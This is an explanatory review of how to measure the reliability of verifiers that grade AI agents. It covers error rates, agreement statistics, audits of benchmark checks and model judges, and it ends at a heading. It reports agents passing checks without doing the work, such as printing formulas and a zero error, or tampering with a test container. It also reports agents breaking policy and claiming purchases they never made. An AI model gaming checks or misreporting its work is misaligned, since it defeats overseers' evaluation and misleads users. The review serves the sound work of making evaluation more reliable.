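# Measuring how reliable the verifiers of AI agents are: disagreement, wrong acceptance and audits of recorded runs

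## What verifiers do and how their errors are counted

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. It can query a database, edit files, run code or send messages, and it chooses each step based on the results of earlier ones. A verifier is an automated procedure that accepts or rejects the result. Developers use verifiers to compare agents, to choose which attempts a model should learn from, and to stop bad actions before they take effect. But verifiers also make mistakes, so a reported success rate reflects both the agent's errors and the verifier's. To measure a verifier, evaluators compare its verdicts with more trustworthy ones and count the mismatches. Most of the confusion about error rates comes from dividing these counts by different totals.

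### Runs, cases and rounds

Suppose a customer asks an airline to move a flight from Tuesday to Thursday. The agent looks up the reservation, reads the fare rules, quotes the price difference, waits for the customer to agree, calls the tool that changes the booking, and reports back. A *run* is one such attempt, from the request to the end of the agent's work. A *trace* is the stored record of a run's messages, tool calls, results and changes to the database. A *case* is the request together with the customer's details and the starting state of the database. Language models do not always act the same way twice, so evaluators usually run an agent on the same case several times. A *repeat* is a new run of the same case under the same conditions. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) took 90 airline and retail cases from τ²-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers, and ran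 each case three times with each of two models under each of four conditions, which produced 2,160 runs from only 90 different requests.

A *round* is a part of a run in which the agent proposes an action, a verifier rejects it, and the agent revises it. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to three attempts per conversation turn and then let the last proposal through by default.

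Other sources use different terms. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a case a "task", a run a "trial" and a verifier a "grader". It also makes a useful distinction between the transcript and the outcome. An agent may write that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

### Kinds of verifier and kinds of verdict

A *program check* is ordinary code, such as a test suite for a programming task. For the flight change, it may compare the final database with the one a correct run should leave. A *model judge* is a language model that reads the output or the trace, often with a written list of criteria, and returns a verdict. According to Anthropic, program checks are fast, cheap and reproducible, but can reject valid solutions that nobody expected. Anthropic says model judges can handle open-ended work, but they cost more,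 vary from call to call and need to be calibrated against human judgments.

They are less distinct than their names suggest. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, has four verifiers. One is a model judge that relies mainly on the list of database changes, which it compares with those of a reference solution.

A verifier can catch only the errors that show up in the evidence it receives. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied software that writes verifiers automatically. Their τ²-bench verifiers receive the messages and the state of the database before and after the run, while their verifiers for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, receive only the repaired code. Verifiers can also disagree about the same run. In one run that Im describes, a customer asked for a cancellation that the airline's policy forbade, and the agent politely cancelled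 the reservation anyway. The database comparison rejected the run, but a model judge reading the transcript accepted it.

Most verifiers work after the run is over, but a *gate* works during the run and can block an action before it takes effect. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a similar attempt at a forbidden cancellation. A gate stopped the call and returned the violated rule to the agent, which then explained to the customer why the reservation did not qualify.

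A verifier can accept, reject (or block, if it is a gate), or return nothing usable because it crashed, ran out of time or produced text that no parser could read. Someone then has to decide how to count the missing verdict. Im counted an unreadable answer from the judge as a rejection, and a tie between the judge's two calls as an acceptance.

### The table of errors

To test a verifier, we compare its verdict with another that we treat as correct, called the *reference label*. This label usually comes from people, or from an executed counterexample such as an input on which a supposedly repaired program fails. Reference labels also contain errors. Im's two annotators labeled 120 runs independently before meeting to settle their differences. They agreed on whether the agent had handled the task correctly in 84% of the runs, but on whether it had followed the policy in only 65%.

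In a hypothetical example, an agent produces 1,000 outputs, 600 of them correct by the reference label, and a verifier accepts 90% of the correct outputs and 10% of the wrong ones.

| | Label: correct | Label: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 540 | 40 | 580 |
| Verifier rejects | 60 | 360 | 420 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The columns give the verifier's own error rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of correct outputs it accepts, here 540 of 600, or 90%. The remaining 10% is the *false rejection rate*. *Specificity* is the share of wrong outputs it rejects, 360 of 400, also 90%, which leaves a *false acceptance rate* of 10%.

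The 40 wrong outputs that the verifier accepted give three percentages, depending on the total they are divided by. They are 10% of the 400 wrong outputs, which is the false acceptance rate. They are 6.9% of the 580 accepted outputs, the figure that matters to anyone about to use the accepted work. They are 4% of all 1,000 outputs, which is useful for adding up errors but depends on the agent as much as on the verifier.

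If the same verifier checks a weaker agent, which gets only 100 of 1,000 outputs right, it accepts 90 of the correct outputs and 90 of the 900 wrong ones. Half of the outputs it accepts are wrong, although the verifier has not changed.

| Outputs both wrong and accepted | Stronger agent | Weaker agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong outputs | 40/400 = 10% | 90/900 = 10% |
| Share of accepted outputs | 40/580 = 6.9% | 90/180 = 50% |
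| Share of all outputs | 40/1,000 = 4% | 90/1,000 = 9% |

If $c$ is the share of outputs that are correct, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false acceptance rate, then

$$\text{share of accepted outputs that are wrong} = \frac{f(1-c)}{f(1-c) + s\,c}.$$

The verifier would need a false acceptance rate of about 0.7%, instead of 10%, for the weaker agent's accepted work to contain as small a share of errors as the stronger agent's. The acceptance rate is also a misleading measure of how often an agent is right. It is 58% for an agent that is right 60% of the time and 18% for one that is right 10% of the time. Evaluators can correct for this if they know both of the verifier's error rates. These calculations assume that the error rates are the same for both agents, which may not be true, since a strong agent's remaining mistakes could well be harder to spot.

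Published figures do not always make the denominator clear. Im reports a false-pass rate of 39.9% for a model judge on task correctness, which is the share of all runs that were wrong but accepted. By the human labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 runs, about 43% of runs were wrong. The judge's false acceptance rate, the share of wrong runs it accepted, was therefore roughly 92%, and mistaking 39.9% for that rate would make the judge look far better than it was. About 42% of the runs it accepted were wrong.

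*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) judges 8 of 30 web-agent runs to be failures, although another benchmark's annotators had labelled all 30 successful, and reports a false positive rate of about 0.27. The denominator is the number of accepted runs, so this rate belongs in the second row of the table above. Papers also define "positive" differently. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), the false positive rate is the share of incorrect answers that the verifier accepts. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), a false positive is a wrongful rejection, because the positive class is a criterion the agent failed to meet.

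The two-by-two table also has no row for missing verdicts, which can be numerous. *TeamBench* (2026) studied teams of agents in which one member acts as verifier. Of 2,025 runs, 942 ended without a valid verdict. In the other 1,083, the verifier accepted 49.4% of the inadequate work and rejected 6.6% of the valid work. Counting the missing verdicts as failures lowers the false acceptance rate even though the verifier has caught no additional errors.

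Gaps can also start with the agent's run. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) tested one model on chemistry questions and found that the serving software often failed to parse its tool calls. The model got 52% right when scored on outcomes alone, but 97% on the runs that the software had served properly.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest single measure of a verifier is raw agreement, the share of outputs on which its verdict matches the reference label. Raw agreement is 90% for both agents, with 540 plus 360 matches for the stronger agent and 90 plus 810 for the weaker one. But a verifier that rejected all of the weaker agent's outputs without reading them would also reach 90%.

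Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, allows for this. It asks how much of the room above chance agreement the two raters fill. Zhang and colleagues, who score generated verifiers this way, work out the chance term from two shares. Call the share of outputs that the verifier accepts $v$, and the share that the reference label marks correct $r$. If the two sets of verdicts had nothing to do with each other, they would still match on a share

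$$A_{\text{chance}} = v\,r + (1-v)(1-r)$$

of the outputs. Writing $A$ for the raw agreement, kappa is then

$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_{\text{chance}}}{1 - A_{\text{chance}}}.$$ A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

For the stronger agent, $v$ is 0.58 and $r$ is 0.60. Chance agreement is then 0.58 × 0.60 + 0.42 × 0.40 = 0.516, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.516)/(1 − 0.516) = 0.79. For the weaker agent, $v$ is 0.18 and $r$ is 0.10, so chance agreement rises to 0.756 and kappa is 0.144/0.244 = 0.59. The verifier has the same sensitivity, specificity and raw agreement for both agents. Kappa is 0.20 lower for the weaker agent because most of its outputs are wrong, and two raters who both reject most outputs will often agree by chance.

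Kappa is a reasonable way to compare two verifiers on the same outputs, but comparing kappas across benchmarks is risky unless the benchmarks have similar shares of correct work.

Adeniji and colleagues tested a program that labels whether an agent re-checked a tool's answer. It matched the human reviewer on 67 of 81 traces (82.7%), but kappa was only 0.29 because the reviewer had found no re-check in 75 of the 81. A program that always answered "no re-check" would have matched the reviewer more often, on 75 traces, but with a kappa of zero. The tested program reported a re-check 16 times, and 12 of those reports were wrong by the reviewer's labels.

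Missing verdicts, which Zhang and colleagues count as errors, can change kappa a lot. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the verifiers written by one coding tool had a kappa of 0.671 on the attempts they judged, the highest of any tool tested. They returned no verdict on 67 of 189 attempts, and including those lowered kappa to 0.048. The first figure measures how well the verifiers judge, and the second measures how far anyone could depend on them.

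The same literature also uses two statistics related to kappa. Gwet's AC1 replaces kappa's chance term with $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average of the two raters' acceptance rates, and is much less sensitive to an uneven mix of labels (0.81 for the stronger agent here and 0.87 for the weaker). Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and it can handle more than two raters, missing verdicts and graded scales. The choice of statistic can change whether agreement appears to improve. After Im's annotators clarified their policy criterion and labelled the runs again, raw agreement rose from 0.650 to 0.742 and AC1 from 0.315 to 0.595, while kappa fell from 0.317 to 0.306.

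None of these statistics shows whether a verifier errs more by accepting bad work or by rejecting good work. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* could not distinguish two verifiers by their overall accuracy scores, but one of them made about 45 more wrongful rejections in each pass over the data. Which verifier a team would prefer depends on which error it fears more. Reports therefore have to give the rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection alongside any summary score.

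### Unsafe acceptance

In the earlier example of the customer who wants to fly on Thursday, the agent might make exactly the change requested but never confirm who the customer is. A program check that compares databases would accept this run because the final database is the expected one. This is an *unsafe acceptance*, which means that the verifier has accepted an output or action that breaks a safety or policy rule, whether or not the task looks complete.

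Sah and colleagues list three kinds of violation in such tasks: changing data before the identity check, carrying out an irreversible transaction without the customer's explicit consent, and inventing identifiers that are not in the retrieved records. They split the success rate into safe and unsafe successes, each as a share of all runs.

The underlying software often lets violations through without raising an error. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that an airline's cancellation tool may confirm that a reservation exists and then cancel it without checking the fare rules, so a forbidden cancellation succeeds. The final state also preserves little of the relevant evidence. *PolicyGuard* (2026) broke the τ²-bench airline policy into 43 requirements and found that 29 depend on the dialogue or on an earlier look-up, and a look-up does not change the database.

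*Soteria* (2026) describes such a run. A customer asked to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and cancelled both without first checking whether any of the flights had already been flown. The benchmark gave the run full credit. The skipped check is the clearer violation. The upgrade is debatable, because a reference solution in the task set used by *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* also upgrades a reservation before cancelling it.

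How often successful runs break rules depends on which rules count and whether the rate is taken over all runs or only the successes. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined runs that τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, had scored as successes, and found violations in 27% to 78% of them, depending on the model and the domain. For GPT-5 on retail cases, requiring runs to be free of violations lowered the success rate from 0.79 to 0.58, so successes with violations made up 21% of all runs and 27% of the successes. The paper's criteria also cover misstated policies and unanswered questions, so the category is wider than unsafe acceptance. A model judge labelled the violations, but a manual review of all 131 flagged airline runs confirmed about 94% to 95% of them.

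The reference label determines where such runs fall in the two-by-two table. If the label covers only task completion, an unsafe run that finished the job counts as a correct acceptance (the top left cell), and no error rate computed from the table will show that it was unsafe. Im's annotators avoided this by giving separate labels for task, policy and the decision to change data. They judged the task correctly handled in 68 of the 120 runs, and 13 of those 68 failed on at least one of the other two labels.

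Evaluators disagree about which verdict should decide, and they hold four main views. Some would use programs, because a program gives the same verdict on the same evidence and an agent's claims cannot change the result of a database comparison. Others would use model judges once people have checked the judges' verdicts, because much of what makes a run good or bad appears only in the trace and is hard to check with code. A third group would combine several verifiers, because each checks different evidence and may catch what another misses. A fourth would treat automated verdicts only as a first estimate and correct it with a sample of careful human labels.

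## The case for deciding by program

The basic appeal of a program check is that it gives the same result each time it grades the same output, which model judges do not reliably do. Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Graders?*, gave three byte-identical copies of one output to the judge that the data company Scale AI uses in production. The judge scored them 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175, while a program gave all three the same score. Zhang and colleagues scored identical answers twice on 500 tasks in MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool-use tasks that share one model judge. The verdict changed on 72 of the tasks, even with the judge's randomness setting at zero. If a success rate changes between two such evaluations, it is hard to tell whether the agent or the judge is responsible.

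Programs are also faster and cheaper to run than model judges. In *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026), models wrote programs to check agents' work in web services such as Slack and the issue tracker Linear. The median check took 0.58 seconds, compared with 20.69 seconds for a model judge that could make up to twelve calls. Writing a program cost two to eight cents, depending on the model, and the saving on judge calls typically covered this after ten to twelve checks.

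Anyone who disputes a program's verdict can look for the line of code that produced it and change that line. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, a 2026 audit, examined AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps. In two of five task templates, the tests accepted a run that made the same change twice. Adding one line per template to count the changes fixed this without rejecting any correct run. Editing a judge's prompt is less precise, since it can shift verdicts on runs unrelated to the defect.

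### Testing a check with cases of known correctness

Many developers stop testing a verifier once it accepts the reference solution, which proves very little. Shi and colleagues had coding models generate 603 verifier programs for office work in fields such as finance and law, and all of them gave the reference answer full marks. The researchers then corrupted the most important number in the deliverables for 38 tasks, and none of the 38 verifiers failed the corrupted document. In 25 cases the score stayed at 1.0. In the other 13 an individual item caught the error, but averaging reduced the penalty to between 0.4% and 10.7%. Failing the whole document whenever that number is wrong would fix those 13, but the other 25 verifiers would first need a check for the number.

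A fuller test uses several solutions whose correctness the evaluator already knows. For the customer who wants to fly on Thursday instead of Tuesday, it might go like this:

1. Run the reference solution, which the check must accept.
2. Run an agent that does nothing, which the check must reject.
3. Run near-misses, such as moving the flight to Friday or charging the wrong card. The check must reject them all.
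4. Run valid alternatives, such as a run with one extra look-up before the change. The check must accept them all.
5. Count the wrong verdicts and work out the false acceptance and false rejection rates.

The labels must come from the task's requirements, not from the verifier. For *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of professional engineering software, task authors labelled each case before the verifier ran, and a second annotator reviewed the labels without using the verifier's output. After repairs, the verifiers accepted all 96 sampled reference solutions and all 85 alternative ones, and rejected every defective submission. But the defective submissions were either empty or reports that quoted results without the supporting files, so the test provides little evidence of how the verifiers handle submissions that are almost correct.

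Software engineers use mutation testing to make near-misses systematically. *GateTruth* (2026) applies it to benchmarks for hardware design. Its software inserts small faults into a working reference design, for instance by inverting a comparison or deleting an assignment. It then measures what share of the faulty designs the benchmark's tests catch.

The same method can test the test cases. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) damaged the checks inside each verifier one at a time and recorded whether the verdict on any case changed. If none did, the cases could not reveal that the check was missing. They also required each set of cases to expose three trivial verifiers: one that accepts everything, one that rejects everything and one that accepts only the reference solution. This screening and four further checks led them to drop 45 of 267 tasks from existing benchmarks because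 of faults in the source material. They dropped all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, 35 of them because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

### What a low error rate on constructed cases means

*Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the best results for a program check. The agents see example inputs and outputs from scientific software and must write a program that reproduces the software's behaviour. The verifier runs that program on hidden inputs and compares its outputs with those of the original software, using exact matches for categories, tolerances for numbers and special comparisons for shapes.

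The verifier was tuned on 35,873 constructed cases, frozen, and then tested on 1,200 new cases built from 100 tasks by altering reference outputs. Of these, 400 were valid variations and 800 contained errors such as wrong units, distorted shapes or fields that contradicted one another. The verifier accepted 3 of the 800 bad outputs (0.38%) and rejected 6 of the 400 valid ones (1.5%). Two annotators reviewed 200 of the cases without seeing the labels or verdicts. Both of the verifier's error rates were 2% when measured against the annotators' agreed judgments.

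Program checks work best on numerical tolerances. During tuning, the verifier accepted every number at 0.99 times the permitted deviation and rejected every number at 1.01 times. The MCP-Atlas judge is instructed to tolerate deviations of up to 5%. When Zhang and colleagues gave it values 4% off, it wrongly failed them on 100 of 500 tasks, and when they gave it values 6% off, it wrongly passed them on 40.

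But the 1.5% depends on the mix of cases. All six false rejections involved three-dimensional surfaces that were the same shape as the reference but divided into different triangles. Only 24 of the 400 valid cases were geometric, so the false rejection rate was 25% for geometric cases and zero for the rest. An audit with equal numbers of geometric and other valid cases would have produced a rate of 12.5% for the same verifier.

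A larger problem with the 0.38% is that researchers chose the 800 errors, and agents may make different ones. The figure could therefore be too high or too low for agents' work. Li and colleagues examined programs that agents had written in 2,781 workspaces and found that 1,591 returned the same output for different hidden inputs, a crude mistake that is much easier to catch than a wrong digit. A program must also match on every hidden input to pass, so a wrong program has to get past the verifier several times, though a correct one fails if the verifier wrongly rejects a single output. But an agent that keeps revising its work until it passes may find weaknesses in the verifier that no list of planted errors would expose.

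*ProductWebBench* (2026) tests whether agents keep a website working as they extend it. Its verifier accepted all 479 reference solutions and rejected all 479 deliberately bad ones, but it did worse on agents' own work. The paper compares 338 of these verdicts with blind consensus labels and reports that 4.4% of acceptances (about 12 of 275) and 19.0% of rejections (about 12 of 63) were wrong. By those labels, about 63 pieces of work were bad, counting the 12 wrongly accepted and the 51 correctly rejected. The verifier therefore accepted about 19% of the bad work.

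Constructed cases are useful for proving that a verifier has a defect and showing which kinds of error it catches, but they are a poor basis for predicting how often it will be wrong about real runs.

### What audits found in official verifiers

Zhang and colleagues used constructed cases to look for defects in the official verifiers of six benchmarks. For some, they derived the cases mechanically from the reference solution. For Agents' Last Exam, whose 82 audited tasks have about 43,000 lines of checking code, they used two language-model agents, an *auditor* and a *refuter*.

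The auditor reads a verifier's source code and lists the points at which its verdict should change. For each point, it writes a nearly correct solution that should fail and a valid one that should pass, and it reports any defects it suspects. The refuter then receives only the reported defect and the code, and tries to show that the report is mistaken. For example, the auditor may have misread the code, another check may catch the bad solution first, or the behaviour may be intended. Any doubt counts against the report. If the report survives, the researchers confirm that the reference solution earns full marks, then run the proposed counterexample against the real verifier in the same environment.

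The researchers count a defect as confirmed only if the counterexample scores as predicted, because two models can agree on a plausible but mistaken reading of code, while anyone can rerun a counterexample. But this rule leaves many reported defects unconfirmed. The auditor made 723 reports, of which 158 survived the refuter. The researchers executed counterexamples for 70 of these. Of the 70, 36 scored as predicted, 2 did not, 1 crashed, and 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks. This left confirmed defects in 27 of the 82 tasks. Including defects that survived the refuter but were never executed would raise that to 62. The true figure is probably well above 27, since 36 of the 38 conclusive tests confirmed the auditor's report.

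| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Defects confirmed by execution |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 tasks accept a wrong solution or reject a correct one |
| τ²-bench | 146 | 33 tasks accept a near-miss; 24 more accept an agent that does nothing on the database comparison |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 tasks give full marks to the reference patch with one block of changes removed |
| MCP-Atlas (model judge) | 500 | on 72 tasks, two scorings of the same answer disagree; on 47, the judge fails a correct answer that is worded differently |
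| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 6 tasks accept a defective output |
| TB-Science 0.1 | 39 | 3 tasks accept a defective output |

For the last two benchmarks, the table counts only tasks whose reference solution worked in the researchers' environment. The test cases for these benchmarks were generic corruptions, such as multiplying a number by 1.1, and were not aimed at weak points in the code, so the lower counts do not show that these verifiers are better.

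Most of the surviving reports on Agents' Last Exam (91 of 158) described a verifier that was too lenient, while 29 described one that was too strict. In one task, the agent must process a set of transactions, and the verifier compares five totals without checking which customer each transaction belongs to. An agent can therefore get full marks even if it assigns every transaction to "unknown customer". On the 33 τ²-bench tasks in the table, the verifier caught an average of only 53% of near-misses.

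Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, found almost the opposite pattern. They built ReviveBench, a benchmark in which agents restore old scientific software or rebuild industrial software from public specifications. While building and auditing it, they logged 28 defects in their own verifiers, 24 of which rejected correct work and only two of which accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model.

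They found the defects in several ways. One was to solve each case by the method the specification prescribes and check whether the result could meet the pass mark. For four tolerances it could not. Another was to look for agreement among models that had failed. Three models produced exactly the same foreign-currency figures, which differed from the reference because the reference included a scale factor missing from the specification. Agreement is only a reason to investigate, because in another case four models agreed on an area that differed from the reference, and the reference was right. The code that made the reference repaired a self-intersecting polygon before measuring it, and the grading code did not.

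Both of these methods target wrongful rejections, which probably explains much of the 24-to-2 split. People investigate failures, so they notice wrongly rejected runs and overlook wrongly accepted ones, which look like successes. Zhang and colleagues instead searched for bad solutions that would pass, and found many.

One of the two lenient defects was serious. A fluid-dynamics task required a numerical solver, but its verifier took the error measure from the agent's own report. The researchers showed that a 134-line program with no solver could pass by printing formulas given in the specification and reporting an error of zero. They withdrew an earlier claim that high scores on this task showed that agents had built real solvers. The general fix is for the verifier to recompute every such number from the files the agent delivers.

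Defenders of program checks can fairly point out that all of this was repairable. Liu and colleagues re-scored the stored outputs when a repair left the specification unchanged, and had to run the agents again only when a repair added information to it.

### When models write the checks

Writing a program for every task is slow, so developers increasingly ask models to do it. VerifierBench measures how well this works. A model receives the instruction and environment an agent would get, but no reference solution, and writes a verifier. Yin and colleagues then ran the verifiers on 4,993 hidden cases across 222 tasks.

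All 19 models tested were better at rejecting bad solutions than at accepting good ones. They rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. The best model overall, GPT-6-astra, rejected 94.6% and accepted 67.4%. The gap was small for tasks that check a single set of tool calls, where models accepted 79.2% of valid solutions on average. Acceptance fell to 40.2% for code and 27.7% for tasks that depend on the final state of an environment.

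Most of the wrongful rejections (88% to 96% in the nine models with detailed records) came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task. In one banking task, the model wrote a list of permitted tools to stop the agent from making unrelated changes. The list left out a harmless look-up of the customer's dispute history, which the task allowed, so the verifier treated the look-up as a forbidden change. It rejected all nine valid solutions because they all used the look-up. A retail verifier rejected every valid solution because its keyword list for office items did not include headphones.

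Errors run in this direction because a verifier's author has to allow for every good solution, while an agent needs to find only one. A verifier usually consists of many conditions, and a valid solution must satisfy all of them. If each of ten conditions independently had a 5% chance of wrongly excluding a valid solution, only about 60% of valid solutions would pass ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). An invalid solution is rejected if it fails any one condition, even an unjustified one. An unjustified condition can therefore raise the rejection rate for invalid solutions while sharply lowering the acceptance rate for valid ones.

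A model that tests its own verifier tends to miss its faults. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty verifiers. In eight, the model had tried only solutions that its mistaken condition allowed. In the other eight, the model submitted the verifier before any valid solution had passed it. Giving GPT-6-astra more time to reason changed its overall score by about one point or less.

Veritas reports the same tendency, but it shares three authors with VerifierBench, so the two findings are not independent. However, other groups have found it too. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), coding agents wrote checks from a specification and a reference implementation. The agents tended to copy details of the implementation into their checks, which then rejected other code that the specification allowed. None of the four agents tested wrote faithful checks on more than 63% of 291 tasks.

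*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the cause. The models tested were fairly good at judging whether code was correct, but the test suites they wrote accepted only 19% to 42% of correct code. When the prompt already contained a compact rule, the same models could turn it into a program almost perfectly. They had trouble when they had to work out everything that a loose description permits. Reviewers do not easily fix this, because they cannot see what is missing from a list. Models reviewing such lists found planted wrong entries six to seven times as often as planted omissions. These results are for models that answered in one pass. Reasoning closed the gap on tasks with a compact rule but gave mixed results for test suites.

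Chen and colleagues also tried discarding any suite that rejected a solution known to be correct. This cut the false rejection rate from 58%–92% to 5% or less, but only 5% to 39% of suites survived. Many of the discarded suites had sensible test inputs but miscalculated answers. Replacing those answers with the output of a correct program multiplied the number of usable suites by 3.3 to 10.6. Both steps need at least one correct solution, which a new task may lack.

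### Reusing a check when the starting state changes

The cost advantage of programs depends on reusing them, and the correct result can change between uses even if the instruction does not. AgentProofBench tests for this. In one of its tasks, an agent must assign a garden plot to a new person without changing the plot's status. The status was "Active" when the models wrote their verifiers, and Ning and colleagues then changed it to "Dormant". One program had stored the word "Active", so it rejected agents that correctly left the plot dormant and accepted one that wrongly reactivated it. Another program by the same model compared the status before and after the run and judged every outcome correctly.

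Two models wrote 192 programs between them, of which 172 judged every test outcome correctly in the original state. After the change, 163 of those 172 still did. An additional test replayed an old solution that the change had made wrong, and it caught errors in three more programs.

A few bad checks had large effects when the programs decided whether an agent could deliver its work. The study assigned programs to 44 combinations of task and agent, and started each combination from two saved points. Where the program had made no errors in the changed state, the agent delivered correctly both times in 32 of 33 combinations. Where the program had made an error, the agent delivered correctly both times in only 1 of 11. In one run, the agent assigned two issues to the right team, the program rejected the work, and the agent then moved the issues to the old team, which the program accepted. The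 tasks that produced faulty programs may also have been harder, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment, but runs like this one show how a bad check can cause the failure.

The same study found that programs were not always more reliable than model judges. On ordinary runs, the programs' accuracy averaged 92.1% across valid and invalid outcomes, compared with 99.0% for the slower model judge. The programs were better at catching errors planted in collections of records, where they accepted 3.5% of bad outcomes and the judge accepted 31.7%. But they also rejected more valid outcomes there, accepting only 77.8% of them compared with the judge's 98.6%.

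### Can hardening answer the main objection?

The standard objection is that a program tests only what its author thought to write down. The audits show that this applies to careful human authors as well as to models, and some wrong patches are known to pass every official test. Shi and colleagues note that relying on programs also restricts how people can write tasks, because only checkable outcomes count.

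People who write verifiers can search for bugs they missed. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends doing this before a verifier is used in training, by automatically generating outputs that a buggy verifier accepts and a stricter one rejects. Training rewards whatever the verifier accepts, so wrong acceptances that were rare before training can become common.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a loop that searches for weaknesses in a verifier and repairs them. The software first separates the grading from the environment that the agent can alter. This guards against exploits like one cited by Zhang and colleagues, which solved no tasks but scored 100% on three well-known benchmarks because their tests ran in a container that the agent or its patch could modify. One model then reads the verifier's code and looks for a way to pass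 without doing the work, and another repairs the weakness. The loop keeps a repair only after replaying legitimate solutions and having a fresh agent that has not seen the verifier attempt the task. It stops when the first model finds no more weaknesses within its budget, or when the rounds run out.

This is a good answer to many of the defects above, but a failed search shows only that this attacker found no exploit within this budget, and a stronger agent might find one. The safeguard against excessive strictness also covers only the valid solutions that someone has saved or the fresh agent happens to produce, and VerifierBench suggests that program checks are weakest on unfamiliar valid solutions.

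Hardening also works only for requirements that code can test. Zhang and colleagues instruct their verifier-writing agent to mark a requirement as unchecked if the available evidence can't show whether it was met. That is better than inventing a test, but it leaves the requirement without a verdict. Other requirements, such as explaining a refusal clearly or making a chart that makes sense to the person who asked for it, leave evidence that is hard to reduce to rules.

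## The case for model judges checked against people

Suppose someone asks an agent to find a live music event in Nashville on the ticketing site Eventbrite and then find songs by the performers on Spotify. Many events and songs would do, so a program can't just compare the result with a stored answer. A person reading the trace could usually tell whether the agent had done the job. Supporters of model judges argue that the person's verdict is the standard for tasks like this, and that the more often a verifier matches it, the better the verifier is. People also disagree with one another about some runs. If a judge agrees with people as often as they agree with one another, replacing it with another person would cost far more and probably wouldn't bring the verdicts closer to the standard.

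Program checks do badly on many such tasks. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 runs by web agents on five benchmarks, and six experts labelled them for success. The benchmarks' own checks accepted only 55.9% of the runs that the experts judged successful. One check, for a question about the national park nearest to Maine's largest city, accepts only "Acadia National Park" and rejects the same answer in a full sentence. Errors like this can reverse a ranking. On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, the official checks gave the model Qwen2.5-VL a higher success rate than GPT-4o (29.5% against 25.6%), while the experts' labels gave GPT-4o the higher rate (42.3% against 33.3%).

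The model judges of early 2025 had the opposite fault and accepted too many failed runs. Lù and colleagues tested twelve, and at least 30% of the runs each one accepted were failures according to expert labels. The judges often accepted the agent's own account as true. In one run, the user wanted to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. Im's judge also accepted most of the wrong runs it was given. The case for model judges therefore depends on checking each one against people first.

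### How the Universal Verifier reaches a verdict

In April 2026 Microsoft researchers described a judge built to meet this standard, the Universal Verifier, in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. It judges agents that operate websites by clicking and typing, whose traces contain a long series of screenshots. It works in six steps:

1. A model reads the request, but not the run, and writes a *rubric*, which is a list of criteria worth a set number of points each.
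2. A model scores every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion, and the software keeps the few most relevant screenshots for each.
3. A model extracts the evidence from those screenshots and drops any criteria that turned out not to apply.
4. A model scores the rubric using the evidence. It has already scored it once from the agent's actions and text alone, and a difference between the two scores may mean that the agent made something up.
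5. A separate pass looks for side effects that the user did not ask for.
6. A model decides whether the user's goal was achieved, and another step locates and classifies any failures.

The researchers separated writing the rubric from scoring it because a model that did both in one call tended to write criteria that the run would meet. A rubric written first can still include requirements that nobody asked for. For the Nashville request, an early rubric added criteria for ticket prices and web links, and a run failed with 5 points out of 9. The same run passed under the improved rubric with 5 out of 6. The researchers attribute about half of the total gain in kappa to rubric design.

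Some criteria depend on what the agent finds. If the user wants the price of a window seat on a direct flight, the price criterion counts only if a direct flight exists. The rubric also doesn't penalize the same mistake twice. One agent had to find the singer with the longest surname across two boy bands and report his net worth. It lost points for picking Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, but not for then reporting Timberlake's net worth.

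Choosing screenshots separately for each criterion matters because judges become less accurate on long runs, and a single screenshot may hold the decisive evidence. In one run, for example, a research abstract reported an improvement of 2.8%, but the agent told the user it was 6.2%. This method takes a lot of computation. A run with 47 screenshots and three criteria needed 65 model calls.

The verifier gives a process score for how well the agent worked with what it had, and a separate outcome verdict on whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that finds the right product, is blocked by a login page and reports this clearly gets full marks for process but fails on outcome. Side effects usually make the outcome a failure but take only some points off the process score. In one case, a user asked the agent to compare shipping costs for a car part, and the agent also added the part to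 the shopping cart. A rubric written from the request would be unlikely to include this side effect.

### The test against human labels

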